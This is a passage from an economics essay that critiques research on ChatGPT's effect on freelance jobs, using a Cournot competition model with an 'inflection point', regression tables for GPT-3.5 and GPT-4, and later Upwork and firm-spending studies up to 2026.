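But this explains the gap only if the missing 25 are outside the sample, because the average counts months without work as zeros. If the 25 stopped working but kept their profiles, the average would be 32 jobs divided by 100 people, a fall of 20%. The average rises only if the missing 25 closed their accounts before the researchers collected the data, or would normally have joined in 2023 but didn't.

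The freelancers who closed their accounts would also need to have had a large share of the work. If the 25 people who left had only 4 of the original 40 jobs, the 75 who stayed would have gone from 36 jobs to 32, a loss of 11%. Freelancers who delete their profiles probably tend to have little work, so even many departures might leave little for the others to pick up. A shortage of newcomers would have to be worse in web development than in construction design, because the comparison removes any shortage common to both.

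The available evidence on competition suggests the opposite. If posts fell by 21% and bids per post rose by 8.57%, total bids fell by about 14%. The number of bidders could have fallen by 25% only if each remaining bidder sent about 14% more bids. Knowledge at Wharton, describing data on 312,143 freelancers, reports that existing freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer bids after ChatGPT's release, while new freelancers joined in large numbers. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of newcomers between programming and other exposed work, and bids per job rose most in programming. These figures may not come from the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied, but they make a mass departure of web developers unlikely.

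The more plausible explanation is that construction design was weak and established freelancers had an advantage. If so, demand for web development fell somewhat, and people with a good record kept most of their work. Hui and colleagues could test this with the data they already have by comparing Upwork's web developers with data entry workers and then with construction designers, to see whether the sign of the effect changes.

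## Does each occupation have an inflection point, and has AI passed it?

In the model that Qiao and colleagues propose, the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect until AI reaches an occupation's inflection point, after which displacement outweighs productivity. They assume rather than show that each occupation has such a point. Data up to 2026 suggest that the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation, are still losing work, but don't show whether web developers have moved from gaining work to losing it.

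### How the model works

The model is a version of Cournot competition, in which each seller decides how much to supply and the price depends on the total. The sellers are $n$ equally skilled freelancers in one occupation.

AI can do a share $a$ of the tasks in a job, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A job costs the worker $c$ without AI and $(1-a)c$ with it. The price of a job is

$$p = S(a) - b\,(q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n)$$

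where $q_i$ is the number of jobs worker $i$ does, $b$ is the amount by which the price falls when freelancers supply one more job, and $S(a)$ is the most that any client would pay. $S$ falls as AI improves, because more clients use AI instead of hiring someone. Qiao and colleagues argue that it probably falls faster and faster, because satisfied users recommend AI to others, know-how spreads, and companies build AI software for particular occupations.

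A worker's profit is the price minus the cost, times the number of jobs. She takes on more work until another job would add nothing to that profit, which happens when

$$S(a) - (1-a)c - 2b\,q_i - b\sum_{j \neq i} q_j = 0$$

Since all the workers are identical, each does the same number of jobs, $q$, and the other workers together do $(n-1)q$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{(n+1)\,b}$$

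At this output the price is $bq$ above the cost of a job, so each worker's profit is $bq^2$. Jobs and profit therefore rise and fall together.

A small improvement in AI lowers the cost of a job at the rate $c$ and lowers $S$ at the rate $-S'(a)$. Workers gain as long as the first is larger. Their output peaks where the two are equal, and this is the inflection point:

$$S'(a) + c = 0$$

(In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction of its bend. This one is a maximum.)

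Suppose $S(a) = 10 - 4a^2$, $c = 4$, $n = 3$ and $b = 1$. Then $S'(a) = -8a$, and the inflection point is at $a = 0.5$, when AI can do half the tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per worker | Profit per worker | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

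Between the first row and the second, profit rises by 36% while revenue falls by 20%. Revenue in this example starts to fall when AI can do only about 5% of the tasks, because every improvement in AI lowers the price of a job. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that revenue can fall before the inflection point. But the earnings in their study are revenue, not profit, so a fall in earnings doesn't show that AI has passed the point, and the number of jobs is a better guide.

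With each job paying less, earnings should also rise by a smaller percentage than the number of jobs, but the study reports a much larger rise in web developers' earnings than in their jobs. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because the earnings percentage depends heavily on months with no work.

### Can workers recover after a loss?

In the model, a worker's jobs can't recover once an improvement in AI has reduced them. AI must already be past the occupation's inflection point, so any further improvement reduces them again. Qiao and colleagues allow one exception, a major downgrade of AI for safety or regulatory reasons. They advise people in occupations past the inflection point to look for other careers.

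This conclusion depends on the shape of $S$. The loss of clients may speed up while AI is spreading, but it could slow down once the clients who are willing to use AI have switched. The rest might want a person to be responsible for the result, or might not want to learn the tools. Suppose that in the example $S$ falls as before until $a = 0.75$ and then stays at 7.75. Jobs per worker fall from 1.75 at the inflection point to 1.69 at $a = 0.75$, then rise to 1.94 at $a = 1$ because the remaining clients stay and serving them keeps getting cheaper.

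Qiao and colleagues also assume that the inflection point exists. They require that clients leave slowly at first, with $S$ falling at a rate below $c$ when $a = 0$, and quickly at the end, with $S$ falling at a rate above $c$ when $a = 1$. These conditions exclude, among other cases, an occupation in which workers gain from every improvement in AI, although in the Hawaii paper they are described as a way to avoid uninteresting cases. For example, with $S(a) = 10 - a^2$ and the other numbers unchanged, jobs per worker rise throughout, from 1.50 to 2.25. We can't tell from the model which occupations are like this.

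The number of freelancers is fixed too. If one of the three workers in the original example leaves by the time $a = 1$, the other two do 2 jobs each, more than anyone did at the inflection point.

### The test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

One release of a new AI system can't test the model, because there is no separate measurement of where an occupation's inflection point is. A loss of work can be explained by saying that AI has passed the point, and a gain by saying that it hasn't. Qiao and colleagues say that their conjecture makes no quantitative predictions.

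Jobs per worker can rise even when AI has passed the inflection point. In the example, if AI goes from doing 20% of the tasks to 70%, it passes the inflection point at 50%, but jobs per worker still rise from 1.66 to 1.71.

Qiao and colleagues tested the model using the releases of GPT-3.5, the system behind ChatGPT at its launch, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. A loss after the first release and a gain after the second would contradict the model. They replaced the single ChatGPT variable in their regression with two, one for each release. The GPT-3.5 variable stays at 1 after GPT-4 arrives, so the GPT-4 coefficient measures the additional change. The table gives the results for the number of jobs.

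| Occupation | Change after GPT-3.5 | Added change after GPT-4 | Is the GPT-4 change significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.074 | −0.025 | No |
| Professional and business writing | −0.045 | −0.043 | Yes |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −0.037 | −0.044 | No |
| Information security and compliance | +0.106 | −0.064 | No |
| Financial planning | +0.100 | −0.032 | No |
| Community management and tagging | +0.110 | −0.023 | No |
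| Corporate and contract law | +0.126 | −0.005 | No |
| Web development | +0.061 | +0.001 | No |
| Game design and development | +0.070 | +0.026 | No |
| Project management | +0.078 | +0.027 | No |
| Data mining and management | +0.124 | +0.036 | No |
| Marketing, PR and brand strategy | +0.131 | +0.074 | Yes |
| Photography | +0.139 | +0.094 | Yes |

*All figures are in log points, from the August 2024 text.*

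No occupation went from loss to gain, and Qiao and colleagues take this as support for the model. But only the first three occupations began with a loss, so only those three could have contradicted it. If the sign of the GPT-4 change were a coin toss in each, all three would be negative one time in eight. The tutors' first loss isn't statistically significant, so only two occupations clearly began with a loss.

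Qiao and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 pushed information security, financial planning, community management and law past their inflection points. None of the four declines in jobs is significant at the 5% level, nor are the declines in earnings. The estimated decline for law is half a percent. Relative to construction design, all four occupations had more work after GPT-4 than before ChatGPT. These results are consistent with the occupations having passed their inflection points, but also with GPT-4 having had no effect.

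For web developers, the added change is almost zero. Qiao and colleagues count them among the occupations that kept gaining, but the gain in this table comes entirely from the first release.

The timing of the test is another weakness. For translators and web developers, the averages of the monthly estimates match the table only if all of March counts as a GPT-4 month. The GPT-3.5 estimates therefore rest on two months, January and February 2023. The GPT-4 estimates also include any other changes between those months and the rest of the year, such as seasonal differences and clients slowly learning to use the first version. The largest GPT-4 gain is in photography, where a better language model should make little difference, so at least some of the estimated changes probably have other causes.

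### Firms' spending up to 2025

AI has improved many times since GPT-4, so later data could provide a better test. In the Hawaii paper, Qiao and colleagues expected that ChatGPT could eventually replace programmers too, which would turn the web developers' gain into a loss.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied firms that hire freelancers. He used spending records from Ramp, the business payments company where he works, covering the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. All the firms had bought work on freelance platforms, such as Upwork and Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelance work in the second quarter of 2022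 paid for none three years later.

Some of that decline would have happened without AI. A firm that hires a freelancer for a single project stops paying when the project ends. Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, so their spending was likely to drop afterwards.

To isolate the effect of AI, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelance platforms with firms that had relied on them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the heaviest users, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. He estimates that these firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance work. The figure for the next group of firms is $0.30.

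Stevens interprets the small amounts as a cost saving. That is correct if AI did the work the freelancers used to do, but a firm that finished a big project and bought a few AI subscriptions would have the same figures. He also reports that the heaviest users were already spending unusually large amounts on freelancers at the end of 2021, so their spending was more likely to fall later. The records don't separate translation from web development, so they can't show whether either occupation has passed an inflection point.

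### Contracts up to March 2026

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Each had started at least one contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026, so the sample excludes people who closed their accounts.

They gave each freelancer an exposure score, which is the share of tasks in the occupation whose completion time a language model could cut by at least half without loss of quality. The score is close to the $a$ in the model. It is 0.80 for translation, the highest in the data, and 0 for audio production. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed ones. In the last four quarters, up to March 2026, the fall was 9.6%.

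The growing loss fits the model's prediction that workers past the inflection point keep losing as AI improves. But Siddiq and Zhang fitted one straight line through all the occupations, so the loss isn't a direct estimate for translators. The 9.6% is probably too low as a measure of lost work, because they used log(1 + contracts) and more than half of the quarterly records are zeros.

The study contains even less evidence about web developers. Their exposure score is 0.308 for front-end developers, who build the visible part of a website, but only 0.053 for full-stack developers, who build all of it. On the straight line, these scores correspond to losses of about 4% and less than 1% in the last four quarters, but neither figure measures what happened to web developers. The scores also come from research on early language models and don't reflect what coding tools can do now.

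A straight line can't show an inflection point. If AI helped workers in moderately exposed occupations and hurt those in highly exposed ones, contracts would rise with exposure and then fall. Siddiq and Zhang could look for that pattern by estimating AI's effect on each occupation separately.

Siddiq and Zhang also found signs that clients have started to choose cheaper freelancers. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher hourly rates won more contracts. In the last four quarters, this advantage had shrunk by 7.9% more in the most exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. But when they shuffled the exposure scores at random among occupations, about one shuffle in eight gave an effect at least that large, so the result could be due to chance.

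### Web development in 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent evidence on web development comes from staff at OpenAI and Upwork. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared Upwork job posts from the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Web development's share of all posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, the largest drop of any occupation. The share for web and mobile design fell by 0.68 points, and the share for small scripts and utilities fell by 0.35.

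Upwork's list of occupations in this report includes all thirteen that Qiao and colleagues studied, under nearly identical names. This is further evidence that they studied Upwork, so the drop may have happened in the same market where they found a gain in 2023.

But the share of mobile development rose by 2.27 points over the same year, more than web development lost. Clients may have wanted apps instead of websites, and many web developers can build both. A share can also fall while the number of posts rises, and Chin and colleagues don't report the total number of posts for these two periods. They also don't report how many posts led to a contract, or how many developers competed for them.

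Translation is not among the fifteen largest gains or the fifteen largest losses, so its share changed by less than a tenth of a point. That could still be a large change for translators. Professional and business writing lost only 0.10 points, but that was about a fifth of its share.

AI can do more of a web developer's work than it could in 2023. In their August 2024 text, Qiao and colleagues described ChatGPT's role in a typical web project as checking code, finding functions and using basic modules. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, nine of them in software development, between May and August 2025. One web developer told him that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest. Another said that about 40% of her code was no longer written by her. Coding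 tools have improved considerably since those interviews.

The developers disagreed about what this meant for their work. Five of the nine said that AI was replacing freelance work, and one reported that junior positions had disappeared. But another web developer said that web work was still in high demand. None of the nine developers described pressure on prices, although two of the nine freelancers in marketing and writing did. A sample of thirty people recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups can't establish a trend, but Hasan describes something the model leaves out. In the model, a client either hires a freelancer for the whole job or doesn't hire one. If a client builds most of a website and pays someone to finish it, that still counts as one job, even if the freelancer has much less to do.

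Jobs may also be getting larger. Chin and colleagues found that freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days on AI-related contracts than on other contracts in the same field and month. A count of jobs would therefore miss changes in the amount of work, since a web developer could have more work despite fewer contracts, or less work with the same number.

None of this evidence shows web developers moving from gain to loss. Their share of Upwork posts would be expected to fall if they had passed the inflection point, but a shift towards apps could also explain the fall. The earlier gain is uncertain too, because the 2023 estimate depends on construction design, and Demirci and colleagues found that posts for software and web work had already fallen by the middle of that year. If demand was already falling then, the drop in 2026 would continue that decline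 rather than mark a turning point.

Siddiq and Zhang could settle much of this with records they already have. They could follow Upwork's web developers from 2021 to March 2026, compare them with freelancers in several other occupations, and check whether contracts per developer rose in 2023 and fell later.
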